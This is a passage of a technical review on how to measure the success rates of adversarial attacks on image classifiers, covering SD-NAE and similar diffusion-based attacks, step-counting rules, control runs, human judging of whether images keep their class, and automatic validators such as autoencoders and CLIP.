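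A study repeated published evaluations on 100 samples each to measure how often an attack succeeds at some step but not at the last. These cases are called silent successes. One evaluation tested k-Winners-Take-All, a defence that makes the classifier's loss change abruptly as the image changes. After the original attack, the classifier labelled 67% of the images correctly, but 23% of all the images were silent successes. The last-step rule therefore gives an error rate of 33%, and the any-step rule gives 56%. In a test on a detector of Windows malware, 26% of the malicious programs failed to evade it at the end of the attack, but nearly half of these (12% of all the programs) were silent successes.

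Silent success occurred in the original evaluations of only two of the nine image classifiers that Pintor and colleagues examined. Both have a very uneven loss, on which an attack easily steps into a misclassification and out again. SD-NAE might have the same problem, since a small change to the word vector sometimes changes the picture substantially.

Their remedy is to return the best point on the path. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) builds this into a benchmark of 102 attack implementations. Its software wraps the classifier, monitors every query and keeps the best adversarial example, meaning the one closest to the original photograph, whatever the attack returns. An image made from scratch has no original, so the evaluator needs another way to choose.

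One option is to count only the image with the lowest loss, which Dou and colleagues keep in a different experiment, on editing faces. Choosing it needs no human judgment and leaves only one image per run to check. But with SD-NAE's loss, this is the image that the classifier rates least like broccoli, and people may find it unlike broccoli too. The any-step rule avoids this problem by admitting every image, but it gives people more images to check.

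### Scoring each example over all attempts

The same reasoning applies across whole attacks. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise evaluators to score each example over all attempts on it. If S_{i,a} is 1 when attempt a succeeds on example i, the rate to report is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_a S_{i,a}\qquad\text{and not}\qquad \max_a\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}S_{i,a}.$$

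Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 images, with 25 images in common. Each attack alone scores 40%, but together they fool the classifier on 55 images. Carlini and colleagues add that in practice the strongest attack alone often comes close to the combined figure. The any-step rule applies the same calculation within one run, treating each step as a separate attempt.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), a recent version of this approach, fixes the total number of queries in advance and keeps, for each sample, the smallest successful change found by any attack in a pool. Under one of the paper's measures of the size of a change, a set of attacks with 4,000 queries did at least as well as AutoAttack, a standard fixed set of attacks, on 8 of 13 defences. With 12,000 queries, it did so on all 13, so a per-example score is hard to interpret without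 knowing the query budget.

The fooling rate also depends on what counts as an example. SD-NAE counts each pair of a class and a latent as one example, so its ten classes with 20 latents each make 200 examples. If each class were instead one example and its 20 latents were 20 attempts, the fooling rate would be 100%, because Lin and colleagues show successful images for all ten classes. A proper restart keeps the latent and begins again from a slightly shifted word vector. A run from a new latent is a new example and must be included in the denominator.

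Carlini and colleagues' advice is for people testing whether any attack can succeed against a defence, so a rule that favours the attacker is right for them. Crediting a method with its successes is harder, because some of them may come from the number of attempts.

### What twenty chances are worth

An any-step rate can only stay level or rise as the run gets longer. This holds even if the optimisation does nothing useful.

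If each of K independent images has a probability p of fooling the classifier, the chance that at least one does is

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If the 20 images of a run are independent and the classifier has a 1% error rate, the chance that it misclassifies at least one of them is 18%. At a 4% error rate, the chance is 56%. SD-NAE's 43.5% corresponds to an error rate of about 2.8%, so a classifier that got 97 of every 100 images right would produce the same figure without any attack.

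Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found this problem in published work on language models. One attack counted as successful only if the output from the last of its 500 steps succeeded, while the other counted as successful if any of its 392 outputs did. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 independent tries have a 98% chance of at least one success. They argue that the two rates measure different things, and that a fairer comparison would also count the first attack as successful if the output from any of 392 steps succeeded.

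The formula is correct for images that are each made from fresh noise. If the classifier disagrees with the prompt on 4% of a class's untouched images, a set of 20 new ones will include at least one disagreement 56% of the time. But the 20 images of a run all come from the same noise, and each differs from the one before by a small change to one word vector. If the classifier is right about the seventh image by a wide margin, it is probably right about the eighth. Errors therefore come in streaks, and a run of 20 similar images has far fewer than 20 independent chances of a disagreement.

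Some starting images also lead to errors more often than others. Suppose that half of the starts have an error rate of 8% per image and the other half have a rate of zero. The average is still 4%, but even if the images within each run are independent, only 41% of runs would contain an error, compared with 56% if every start were alike. The 18% and 56% figures therefore illustrate the risk but do not estimate how many of SD-NAE's successes were due to chance.

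### Repeated chances without an attacker

Repeated chances to fail can lower a classifier's measured accuracy even when nobody is attacking it. *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* (Shankar, Dave and colleagues, 2019) compared single video frames with up to 20 neighbouring frames each, within about a third of a second. Four trained reviewers removed pairs that looked different or had the wrong label. A ResNet-50 classified 67.5% of the central frames correctly, but its accuracy was 52.5% when it had to classify every frame in a neighbourhood correctly.

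If the errors had been independent, 20 frames at 67.5% would have left an accuracy of about 0.04%, so the errors cluster heavily. The clustering is not complete, because the loss of 15 points means that at least 22% of the correctly classified central frames had a misclassified neighbour. Applied to correct starts, the any-step rule would therefore give a "fooling rate" of at least 22% from the ordinary passage of time.

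SD-NAE's classes are easier, since ResNet-50 assigned the prompted class to at least 90% of the untouched images. The closest match in the video study is a ResNet-50 with extra training on the second of its two datasets. Its accuracy there fell from 91.4% to 82.0%, so by the same calculation, at least 10% of its correct central frames had a misclassified neighbour. Neither percentage can be applied to SD-NAE, because video frames vary through motion and blur, while SD-NAE's images vary through the word vector. Still, it would be unwise to assume that the figure for SD-NAE is zero.

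Shankar and colleagues also found that, for a larger classifier, the drop on their first dataset was 1.8 points smaller after human reviewers removed bad frames. Any rule that picks the image a classifier does worst on, out of many, will tend to pick flawed images.

A classifier that behaves randomly gives a run extra chances to succeed. One of the defences that Pintor and colleagues re-examined transforms each image at random before classifying it. They report silent successes on 33% of the samples and a final accuracy of 32%. If the classifier's answers were fixed, the first figure could not exceed the second, because the classifier gets every silent success right at the end of the run. The classifier probably gave different answers to the same image at different times. Räber and colleagues had the same difficulty with a defence that cleans images by a random diffusion process. It sometimes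 caused errors on images that were otherwise classified correctly, which made success rates harder to compare. For such a classifier, the evaluator should save the successful image and classify it again several times before counting it.

### Measuring chance with a control run

A control run shows how much of an any-step rate comes from having many chances. It uses the same starting image, number of steps and step size as the adversarial run, but makes random changes instead of following the gradient.

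For SD-NAE, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Take the noise, prompt and starting image of an adversarial run, and look up how far the word vector had moved from its original position at each of the 20 steps.
2. Draw a random direction and move the original vector along it by those same 20 distances.
3. Generate an image at each position and classify it with ResNet-50.
4. Apply the same step rule and the same check of the true class, without telling the judges which kind of run an image came from.

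Lin and colleagues came close to running such a control. To show that small movements preserve the class, they moved a word vector along a fixed random direction, changing every coordinate up or down by the same amount, and displayed the resulting images. They could have measured a control rate by running such images through ResNet-50 for all 200 starts.

A control that matches the recorded distances is better than one that takes random steps of the right size. SD-NAE's 20 steps can move each coordinate by 0.02 only if they all go the same way. If each step had a new random direction, the steps would partly cancel, and each coordinate would typically move about 0.0045. The random-step control would therefore stay much closer to the starting image, and would probably find fewer errors for that reason alone.

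Moving the same distance in a random direction may change the picture less than following the gradient does, because most directions probably have little visible effect. A stricter control would also match the visible change in the image. If the stricter control fools the classifier much more often than the one that matches only distance, then large changes to the picture cause errors even when they aren't aimed at the classifier.

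As a hypothetical example, if 16 of 200 control runs succeeded (8%), SD-NAE's success rate of 43.5% (87 of 200) would be 35.5 percentage points higher, and the gradient would account for most of its successes. If 70 control runs succeeded, the difference would be only 8.5 points. Those 70 images would still be real errors of interest to someone testing ResNet-50, but there would be little reason to compute gradients to find them.

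Some indirect evidence suggests that SD-NAE's fooling rate of 43.5% is not mostly chance. When Lin and colleagues altered the noise instead of the word vector, the rate was 10%, and when they altered the encoding of the whole prompt, it was 20%. Both variants were also attacks with the same definition of success, and neither came near 43.5% despite having many chances. However, the variants may have changed the pictures less, which would have given them fewer real chances. Control runs would separate the two explanations, and they take less computation than adversarial runs because they need no gradients.

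Chouldechova and colleagues recommend a similar baseline for language models. A new attack that gets many tries should clearly outperform repeating the unaltered request as many times. In their tests, repetition was a strong competitor. Carlini and colleagues use random search to check the attack itself. They suggest trying at least 10,000 random changes per example. If this search finds errors that the attack missed, the attack needs improvement.

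### Stopping at the first misclassification

Stopping a run at the first image the classifier gets wrong saves computation and leaves at most one image per run to check. But that image may be a bad picture, and the run then fails the strict check, even if the next step would have produced a clear picture of broccoli that the classifier also mislabeled.

This could happen because the optimisation passes through a few distorted images and then recovers, or because the first misclassified image is a borderline case that the judges reject, with a clearer one soon after. In both cases the first-misclassification rule records a failure of the method when the run only stopped at an unlucky point. A program could instead stop at the first image that passes the whole check, which would give the any-step rate, but then a person or an automatic judge would have to check each misclassified image while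 the run is paused.

In SD-NAE, 24 of the 400 broccoli images made during optimisation (6%) did not look like normal broccoli. If the first misclassified images were no more likely than the rest to look abnormal, stopping at them would lose about 6% of the successes that a run would otherwise have had. The loss is probably larger, because an image that no longer looks like broccoli is more likely to get another label.

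The total of 24 also doesn't show how the bad images were distributed across runs. Each run has 20 images, so the bad ones came from at least two runs and could have come from all 20 runs. If all 20 images in one run were bad and four in another were, the choice of rule hardly matters. If every run had one bad image early on, stopping at the first misclassification could invalidate most of the successes. Lin and colleagues write that a natural-looking adversarial image typically appears as well, which is an argument for their any-step rule.

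The optimisation does not seem to have made bad pictures more common, since 8% of the untouched broccoli pictures were bad. But the filter on starting images may have removed some of the bad ones.

### What SD-NAE's step data can tell

Lin and colleagues state their success rule in two ways. In the main text, a run succeeds if ResNet-50 misclassifies the image at any step. In the appendix, the image must also still show the intended class. Both report a success rate of 43.5%. The appendix is the better guide to what they did because it is more detailed and describes human inspection, but someone who read only the main text would think the rate was based on ResNet-50's labels alone. The main text's rule would also count runs in which ResNet-50 misclassified only images that no longer showed the intended class. Lin and colleagues don't report how many such runs there were.

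They report that the first adversarial example appeared after 9.66 steps on average, and they conclude that the method doesn't really need 20. The average must cover only successful runs, because counting the 113 failures as 20 steps each would have made it at least 11.3.

An average first success at step 9.66 is weak evidence that 20 steps are more than enough. If the first successes had been spread evenly over steps 1 to 20, the average would have been 10.5, and the success rate would still have been climbing steadily when the runs ended. A constant chance of success at each step fits even better. If every run that had not yet succeeded had a 2.8% chance at each step, 43.5% of the runs would succeed within 20 steps, and their first success would come after 9.6 steps on average, which is almost exactly what Lin and colleagues found.

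The match does not mean that SD-NAE works by chance, because many other patterns of success have the same average, including one in which nearly all successes come at steps 9 and 10 and none later. If the chance of success were constant at each step, the success rate would be 25% after 10 steps, 43.5% after 20 and 68% after 40, whereas if successes were bunched around step 10, the rate would stay at 43.5% however long the runs continued. Lin and colleagues had the information to distinguish these patterns, because they must have recorded the step of each first success to calculate the average.

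### What to report

The most useful addition to a single rate is a curve of success against steps:

$$R(t)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\big[\,\exists\,s\le t:\ g_{i,s}=1\,\big].$$

One curve can show the share of runs that have succeeded by step t. Its value at the last step, T, is the any-step rate, and a reader who prefers a budget of 10 steps can read the value at t = 10 instead. A second curve can show the share of runs whose image at step t itself meets the criterion, and its value at T is the last-step rate. The gap between the two curves at T is the share of silent successes, which are runs that met the criterion at an earlier step but not at the last one. A third curve, for the control runs, shows how much of the first curve's rise comes from having more chances to succeed.

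Carlini and colleagues advise plotting success against the number of iterations until it levels off, then doubling the number to see whether anything changes. In their setting, a limit on the size of the pixel change keeps the picture recognisable however long the attack runs, but generated images have no such limit. *Finding DoRI* (2025), a study of whether diffusion models have memorised particular training images, reports that unconstrained optimisation of the prompt's embedding could force a model to produce arbitrary images, which made the test for memorised ones meaningless. Restricting the embedding did not solve the problem, but capping the search at 50 steps did. With that cap, the search still succeeded for memorised images and failed for the others.

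For an attack like SD-NAE, the step budget is therefore part of the definition of success, and the evaluator should fix it before seeing the results. Doubling the budget on a few runs is still worthwhile. If the strict rate keeps rising while more images stop showing their intended class, the successes in the longer runs come from a stranger set of images. The evaluator should include this in the report.

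The budget should include restarts. Ten restarts of 20 steps give each starting image 200 chances, so reporting only "20 steps" would understate the search tenfold. Cinà and colleagues count forward and backward passes through the classifier, because one iteration of an attack can include several passes. One run of SD-NAE makes 20 forward and 20 backward passes through ResNet-50, but most of its computation is probably in the generator, which removes noise 400 times per run. An evaluator of generated images should report both the classifier passes and the generator steps.

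Saving every image with the classifier's answer and the step number also helps, because anyone could then recompute the success rate under a different step rule without generating new images. Chouldechova and colleagues note that mismatched success rates often can't be repaired afterwards because the original experiments didn't keep detailed enough records. SD-NAE's 4,000 images are only 128 by 128 pixels each, so keeping them all takes little space.

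## Having people check which class the image shows

Strict success depends on both the classifier's answer, which is already recorded, and the image's true class. The most direct way to find the true class is to ask people which class the image shows.

### Which images to show

People need to label the misclassified images, because only those can make a run succeed. Labelling a random sample of the generator's output instead would overstate how many of them show the intended class, because the generator's own mistakes make up a larger share of the images the classifier gets wrong. Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs*, measured this effect on handwritten digits. As a baseline for their attack, they took an ordinary generator and kept only the images that a classifier got wrong. People saw the intended digit in 66% of them.

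Even a generator with a low error rate can cause a large share of the disagreements between the classifier's label and the requested class. Suppose the generator draws the wrong digit in 1% of its images, and the classifier correctly identifies the digit drawn in each of those, so its label differs from the request. If the classifier also misreads 2% of the properly drawn digits, about a third of the disagreements come from the generator's errors.

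The evaluator should mix the misclassified images with others whose class is known. If the judges are checking for broccoli, for example, real photographs of broccoli show whether they can recognise it. Meaningless images and photographs of cauliflower show how often they accept images they should reject.

Images from one run look alike, so a judge who has just seen clear broccoli will probably see a blurred version as broccoli too. It is better to give the images from a run to different judges, or at least to space them far apart.

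### Asking for the class

It is safest to ask judges "Which class does this picture show?" and give them a list of classes with a "none" option. "Is this broccoli?" is quicker to answer, but a judge who has just read the word may see broccoli in a vague green shape. A "no" also doesn't distinguish a picture of cauliflower, which could still be a loose success, from one that shows nothing recognisable.

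A longer list of options also reduces the effect of careless answers. Song and colleagues showed ten images per page, each with a button for every digit and one marked "N/A". Someone clicking at random would pick the intended digit one time in 11, but would answer "yes" to a yes-or-no question half the time. If five people all guess, most of them will pick the intended digit 0.65% of the time with 11 buttons, and most will answer "yes" 50% of the time with two.

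Without a "none" button, a judge who can't recognise any class in an image still has to pick one, and the closest match is often the intended class. Some people don't use the button even when it is available. Fazlija and colleagues screened their participants with a colour-vision test, and many of those who failed had not chosen "I don't see a digit" when that was the right answer. The known images should therefore include some whose correct answer is "none".

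Judges should not know which class the classifier predicted. If they know it predicted "cauliflower", they may start to see cauliflower or assume that the experimenter wants them to disagree. The bias could go either way, so the evaluator can't correct for it afterwards.

ImageNet has far too many classes to offer people every one as an option. When Collins and colleagues tested their attack, NatADiff, they asked people whether each image contained the true class, the adversarial class (the wrong answer that the attack aims for) or neither. None of these options suits a picture that contains both classes, such as a jellyfish beside a broom, and a classifier that labels that picture "broom" is hardly wrong. NatADiff may well produce such pictures because it steers each image partly towards a prompt that names both classes.

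In the bird-or-bicycle contest that Brown and colleagues proposed in 2018, judges say whether each picture contains a bird and, separately, whether it contains a bicycle, counting toys and drawings. They can answer "definitely" or "I'm not sure, but my best guess is", and "definitely" means that they are also confident no other judge would say the opposite. Because every judge answers the same two yes-or-no questions about every picture, the questions don't hint at the right answer.

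If one class is definitely absent and the other may be present, the judges also mark the outline of the largest bird or bicycle. They say whether it is complete, unobstructed and real, and a photorealistic rendering counts as real. The contest accepts the picture only if every judge is certain about both classes and the object passes these checks and fills at least half the image. These rules suit a contest in which one accepted picture can defeat a classifier. They would probably reject many clear pictures from SD-NAE, such as one of a fountain cut off at the edge.

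For SD-NAE, the judges could choose from a list containing the ten intended classes, the wrong answers that ResNet-50 gave most often, "more than one of these", "something else" and "can't tell". The list has to be the same for every image. If it included both broccoli and cauliflower only for the broccoli images, the judges would soon work out the prompt.

### Who should judge

Lin and colleagues judged SD-NAE's images themselves. They were unlikely to confuse the ten classes they had picked, but anyone who chose those classes can guess the prompt from a half-recognisable picture, and researchers benefit from judging their own attack generously. This matters little for a clear picture of a lion but more for a borderline image, which can decide the outcome of a run by itself under the any-step rule.

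Authors who have to judge their own images can hide the file names, mix in control images, label the images separately and publish every image they accepted. Brown and colleagues planned to release every submitted image with each judge's answer under an anonymous number. A defender could appeal against an image that the judges had accepted. Before awarding the main prize, a review board would also re-examine every submitted image and check that the rejected ones were invalid, since wrongly rejecting a valid image would favour the defender.

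Paid participants have no stake in the result, but some don't pay attention. Fazlija and colleagues designed SCOOTER, a framework for online studies of adversarial images, largely to deal with this problem. Participants first take the colour-vision test, where they must get all five images right. Then they see six pairs of images and must spot the altered one in at least five. The main task has 106 images, including six attention checks. Three of these are badly corrupted pictures that anybody should call modified, and three contain a written instruction to choose a particular answer. Anyone who fails two of the six checks is excluded.

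Many of the people invited to judge images are screened out or drop out. Of the 128 people invited to the first SCOOTER experiment, 17 failed the colour-vision test, 16 failed the comprehension test and 5 failed the attention checks. Another 16 left early, never started or had technical trouble, so 74 remained. Over all six experiments, 346 of 599 people remained. At that rate, an evaluator who needs 50 judges would have to invite almost 90 people.

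Most of this also applies to a study of classes. In the comprehension test, people would label real photographs of the intended classes and their lookalikes. Fazlija and colleagues also suggest excluding people who average 2.5 seconds or less per image, or who give the same answer at least 11 times in a row. With ten classes in random order, a much shorter streak would be suspicious.

### How many misclassified images keep their class

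Published studies differ widely on how often an image that fools a classifier still shows its intended class. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) report the highest figure in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. They altered images of rooms, buildings, cars and cats by changing the internal variables of StyleGAN, an image generator.

| Study | Images | Judges and rule | Intended class kept |
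|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 1,000 misclassified images of each digit, for each of two classifiers | five per image, majority | 86.6% and 88.8% |
| Dunn and colleagues | misclassified digits | 100 judges for each pair of intended class and target | 80% |
| Poursaeed and colleagues | 4,800 images from 12 classes | three per image, majority | 99.2% |
| Collins and colleagues | 60 images from 148 easy ImageNet classes | 22 people, share of answers | 91% |

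Song and colleagues first tested their judges on real handwritten digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes matched the known label. Careless judging therefore can't explain why 11% to 13% of the generated digits failed the check. But the test used clear digits, so it doesn't measure how often the same people would accept an ambiguous one.

An evaluator who reports only the averages would also conceal a very poor result for the digit 1. Of the misclassified images meant to show a 1, only 48.3% actually showed one for one classifier and 57.3% for the other, so about half the apparent successes on this digit were not successes. This digit accounts for nearly four in ten of all the failures, and without it the overall figures would be 90.8% and 92.3%. A 1 is little more than a single stroke, so perhaps the attack can't vary it much before it becomes a 7 or a smudge.

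Dunn and colleagues retrained a generator to produce digits that a particular classifier gets wrong. The share of images that kept their class was 80% against a classifier with proven resistance to small pixel changes and 90% against an ordinary one. A plausible explanation is that a more resistant classifier forces the attack to distort the digit further. If so, the share depends on the classifier as well as the generator, and an evaluator can't reuse a figure from another experiment. Having 100 judges per pair of digits gives a good average for each pair, such as 4s meant to be classified as 9s, but it establishes the class of an individual image only if several judges label that image.

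Several things probably helped Poursaeed and colleagues reach 99.2%. They stopped each attack as soon as the classifier was wrong, which took between four and nine updates on average. Their classes, such as bedrooms and cats, are mostly far apart. They describe an interface that shows the possible labels and don't mention a "none" button, so a judge may have had to guess at an unrecognisable picture. Still, as one would expect, more images kept their class when they changed only fine details (99.7%) than when they changed coarser features such as pose and furniture (98.7%). The later paper *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training* (Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues, 2021) reports the same study with the same numbers, so it doesn't independently confirm the result.

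None of these percentages is comparable with SD-NAE's 43.5%, which is a share of all runs and not of misclassified images.

### NatADiff's success rates include the flips

Collins and colleagues showed 22 people 60 images they had made to fool ResNet-50. Participants gave the true class in 91% of cases, the adversarial class in 7% and neither in 2%. The researchers call the combined 9% of other answers the label-flip rate and note that another diffusion attack had a rate of 10% on handwritten digits.

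Their headline success rates are not adjusted for this. They are the percentage of images that the classifier gets wrong, which is the label-only check. On ResNet-50 itself, the rate is 96.9% when the target is a random wrong class and 99.3% when it is a similar one. If 9% of the images in each group no longer showed the intended class, and ResNet-50 assigned all of those to a different class, the strict rates would be about 88% and 90%.

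The correction could be larger for classifiers that weren't used to make the images. When an image has flipped, so that it really shows the adversarial class, a good classifier will label it as that class, and the label-only check will count this correct label as an error. Flipped images are therefore especially likely to "fool" other classifiers. The images aimed at a similar class fooled ViT-H, a large classifier of a newer design, 45.3% of the time. If that figure includes all the flipped images, the strict rate is 36.3%, and about a fifth of the apparent successes are false.

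The judges also didn't see the attack's worst images, because the human study included only images made with ResNet-50. When Collins and colleagues used ViT-H to guide the attack towards random classes, many pictures had visible flaws, and they acknowledge that these artificially raised the success rate. They argue that an attacker could look through the images and discard the flipped ones before using them, but the discarded images would then count as failures.

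### Looking unaltered is a separate matter

SCOOTER's participants judged whether an image looked altered, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). Each person rated 50 real photographs and 50 photographs modified by a single adversarial attack. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks, with 50 to 74 people each, and collected 34,600 ratings in total.

To check whether the altered images look as real as the originals, they tested whether the data rule out a gap of more than 0.2 points, in either direction, between the average ratings of real and altered images. Finding no significant difference would not have been enough, because a small study can miss a difference that exists. All six attacks failed the test, with gaps ranging from 1.1 points for the best attack to 2.7 for the worst.

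These results don't settle whether the images kept their class. Natural Color Fool, an attack that recolours parts of a photograph, got the lowest rating for its altered images. In one example, it added prominent red colouring to a picture of a green lizard. The alteration is obvious and the lizard is presumably still recognisable, but a judge might reasonably hesitate because ImageNet's class is "green lizard". Another attack, ACA, produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals, yet they got a better average rating. An ordinary photograph of cauliflower would also get a very good rating on SCOOTER's scale, even if it was supposed to show broccoli.

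Studies that asked people both whether an image looked real and which class it showed got very different answers to the two questions. In Poursaeed and colleagues' study, judges called only 74.7% of StyleGAN's unaltered images real, and 74.3% or 70.8% of the altered ones, depending on the method. But nearly all the altered images kept their class. Dunn and colleagues had people pick the generated image out of ten. They missed it 50% of the time, compared with the 90% expected if the fakes were perfect. Dunn and colleagues still count any recognisable image as a valid adversarial example, even if it doesn't look realistic.

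Fazlija and colleagues' definition separately requires the altered image to have the same most common human label as the original, but SCOOTER's rating scale doesn't test this. An evaluator who cares about both class and appearance has to ask about each, preferably with different people, since someone looking for signs of editing may examine the object less carefully.

### When the judges disagree

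The evaluator has to decide in advance how to handle disagreement between judges. Suppose each judge has a 10% chance of accepting an image that doesn't show the intended class and a 10% chance of rejecting one that does, and the judges err independently.

| Rule for accepting an image | Bad images accepted | Good images rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 10% | 10% |
| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
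| Majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| All of three | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| All of five | 0.001% | 41.0% |

Requiring all the judges to agree makes sense when one wrongly accepted image does great harm, as in the contest. For a fooling rate, a better default is to require at least three of five judges to choose the same class, because rejecting a quarter or more of the good images also distorts the result. If two judges say broccoli, two say cauliflower and one says "can't tell", the evaluator should record the image as "none" because no class has three votes.

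The calculation assumes that people's errors are independent, which is realistic for misclicks but not for a picture halfway between broccoli and cauliflower. If most people misread a picture in the same way, adding judges only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Persistent disagreement often comes from the image itself. Fazlija and colleagues' definition uses the most common human label, so it treats a 51–49 split the same as a 99–1 split, although they avoid most such cases by assuming that the original image has exactly one correct label.

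Reporting how the votes divided on each image therefore helps. Collins and colleagues give the share of answers, not a verdict for each image. If all 22 people saw the same 60 images, the 9% is about 119 of 1,320 answers. Nearly everyone may have rejected the same five or six images, or a few people may have rejected each of the 60. A majority vote would exclude five or six images in the first case and none in the second.

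### Classes that people confuse

Judges sometimes disagree because they don't know the classes. ImageNet includes many breeds of dog, which untrained judges often can't tell apart. Collins and colleagues avoided this problem by limiting their study to 148 easily recognised classes. Song and colleagues chose digits and the gender of faces partly because workers find these easier to classify than items of clothing or small photographs of objects.

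This is sensible, but the result applies only to easy classes. Collins and colleagues also report success rates on a dataset of pet breeds, and their judges didn't label any of those images. One version of their attack aims for the class whose name is closest in meaning to the true one. For a dog, that will often be a similar breed, so the flips that people are least able to notice may be among the most likely.

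An evaluator who wants to keep such classes can train the judges with reference photographs or merge the classes. Poursaeed and colleagues merged classes in one experiment with cars and cats, accepting any relevant ImageNet class as correct. After a merger, the classifier is wrong only if its answer lies outside the merged group. The fooling rate will usually fall, because mistaking one terrier for another no longer counts as an error.

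Judges' answers on the real photographs in the mix show which classes need to be merged. If judges label 15% of real hamsters as guinea pigs, the same label on a generated hamster is weak evidence that the attack changed the animal.

### Small errors add up over a run

Under the any-step rule, judges get several chances to make the same mistake. Suppose that a run contains ten misclassified images, none of which shows the intended class, and that the judging procedure wrongly passes such an image 1% of the time. The chance that at least one gets through is

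$$1-(1-0.01)^{10}=0.096,$$

or about 10%. With a 5% error rate it is 40%. Under the last-step rule, the chance would stay at 1% or 5%.

These figures assume independent errors. Judges' mistakes on similar images will tend to cluster, as the classifier's do, which lowers the chance of at least one mistake in a run of ten images. However the errors depend on each other, that chance is at least the error rate per image and at most ten times that rate, so with a 1% error rate it is between 1% and 10%.

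Wrong rejections do not cancel out wrong acceptances. Under the any-step rule, one wrong acceptance can make a run a success, while a wrong rejection changes the result only if no other image in the run passes. Judges who are equally likely to err in either direction therefore bias the fooling rate upward. If 50 of 200 runs each contained ten bad images, and judges wrongly accepted each image with an independent probability of 1%, about five runs would falsely count as successes, adding 2.4 percentage points to the fooling rate. An error rate of 5% would add 10 points.

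The evaluator can largely solve this problem by showing one accepted image from each successful run to a second panel of new judges, who don't know that anyone has accepted it. If they also have a 1% error rate and err independently of the first panel, the chance that a run of ten bad images counts as a success falls from about 10% to 0.1%. For a result like SD-NAE's, this requires checking 87 extra images. The evaluator should decide beforehand what to do if the second panel rejects an image, because trying more images from the same run until one passes would let the errors accumulate again.

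The judges' error rate has to come from the known bad images in the mix. If judges reject all 30 of 30 such images, their true error rate could still easily be several percent. It takes about 300 rejections without a mistake to be reasonably confident that the rate is below 1%.

### What the judging costs

Researchers often give cost as a reason for having people judge fewer images. Dunn and colleagues attacked five classifiers with proven resistance but paid people to label the images for only one. Brown and colleagues planned to limit each team to ten submissions a day because people had to look at every image.

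In SCOOTER, Fazlija and colleagues estimate that a study with 50 participants costs about £215, including payments to people who fail the screening. The study yields 5,000 ratings, so each rating costs about 4.3 pence. Choosing a class from a list may take longer than rating an image, but probably not several times longer.

SD-NAE would have needed about as many answers. Its 87 successful runs produced their first adversarial image after 9.66 steps on average. If every later image in those runs was also misclassified, there were nearly 1,000 images to judge, plus any misclassified images from the failed runs. Five judgements per image would cost about £215 for 1,000 images and only about £860 for all 4,000.

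The evaluator can avoid most of the judging by doing it in rounds. In the first round, the judges see one misclassified image from each run that has any. In each later round, they see another from each run that hasn't yet had an image pass. If most misclassified images pass, most runs will need only one judged. Under the any-step rule, this gives the same result as judging every misclassified image.

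Larger experiments need sampling. Collins and colleagues made 2,000 images in each of six main settings. Labelling all 12,000 five times would cost about £2,600, and labelling 200 from each setting the same way would cost about £260. Each of their images is a separate attempt, so a random sample of images is also a random sample of attempts.

With SD-NAE, the evaluator has to sample whole runs. If the judges saw only two of the ten misclassified images in a run, they might miss the only one that still shows the intended class and makes the run a success, so the estimated fooling rate would be too low. Judging every misclassified image in 50 randomly chosen runs avoids this bias, but the estimate is less precise.

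A sample should also cover every class. If everyone in NatADiff's study saw the same 60 images, those images covered at most 60 of its 148 classes. A class as bad as Song and colleagues' digit 1 could easily have been missing, or have appeared only once and had its failure put down to chance. For SD-NAE, five runs from every class would be a better sample than 50 drawn without regard to class.

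## Checking the class automatically

Paying people to judge every image is expensive when an experiment produces tens of thousands, and too slow when a program must decide during a run whether to stop. Evaluators therefore often use software as the oracle. But some of this software only checks whether an image resembles the training data, and an image can pass that check while showing the wrong class.

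### What each kind of checker tests

An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and then rebuilds the image from them. It rebuilds an image well only if the image resembles its training data. A validator based on an autoencoder therefore measures the reconstruction error and rejects the image if the error exceeds a threshold. DAIV and SelfOracle, two validators from research on testing classifiers, both train their autoencoders on the classifier's training images and differ mainly in how they set the threshold.

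Dola and colleagues (2021) proposed the validator DAIV in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, after finding that three existing test generators produced many invalid images. DAIV uses an autoencoder that returns a mean and a variance for each pixel, and it combines the reconstruction error and the variance into a fidelity score. To set the threshold, the evaluator needs a second dataset that the validator should reject, such as pictures of clothing for a digit classifier, and chooses the cut-off that best separates the two datasets. SelfOracle, from research on self-driving cars, doesn't need a second dataset. It fits a probability distribution to the reconstruction errors on the training images, and the evaluator sets the threshold by picking a false-alarm rate. At a rate of 0.01%, SelfOracle should reject one ordinary image in 10,000.

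Neither validator uses the intended class, so a normal-looking 7 passes whether the experimenter asked for a 7 or a 1. These validators can at best test whether an image is valid, not whether it preserves the label.

An evaluator can check the class with a second classifier by requiring its output to be y. Unless the evaluator also sets a minimum confidence, however, the classifier assigns every image a class from its list, even if the image shows none of them. It may also recognise an object that people can't see, as the networks in Sato and colleagues' experiment did.

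CLIP is a pair of neural networks that its developers trained on 400 million images with captions. One network, E_I, turns an image into a vector, and the other, E_T, does the same for a text. The checker compares the image x with a text t_y, such as "a photo of broccoli":

$$\text{sim}(x,t_y)=\frac{E_I(x)\cdot E_T(t_y)}{\|E_I(x)\|\,\|E_T(t_y)\|}.$$

An evaluator can calculate an image's CLIP similarity to every class on the list and require "broccoli" to come first. This is better than accepting every image whose similarity to "broccoli" is above a threshold, because a cauliflower looks much like broccoli and may pass too. Comparing all the classes makes CLIP a second classifier, which also needs a "none" option.

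The comparison has to use the image, not just the prompt. *Discovering Failure Modes of Text-guided Diffusion Models via Adversarial Search* (Liu, Kortylewski and colleagues, 2023) added one artificial word vector to the prompt "A photo of a cat". The altered prompt's CLIP similarity to the original (0.742) was still higher than its similarity to "A photo of a car" (0.546), yet the generator always drew a car. A check that compares only prompts would miss this change, and SD-NAE's penalty R has the same weakness.

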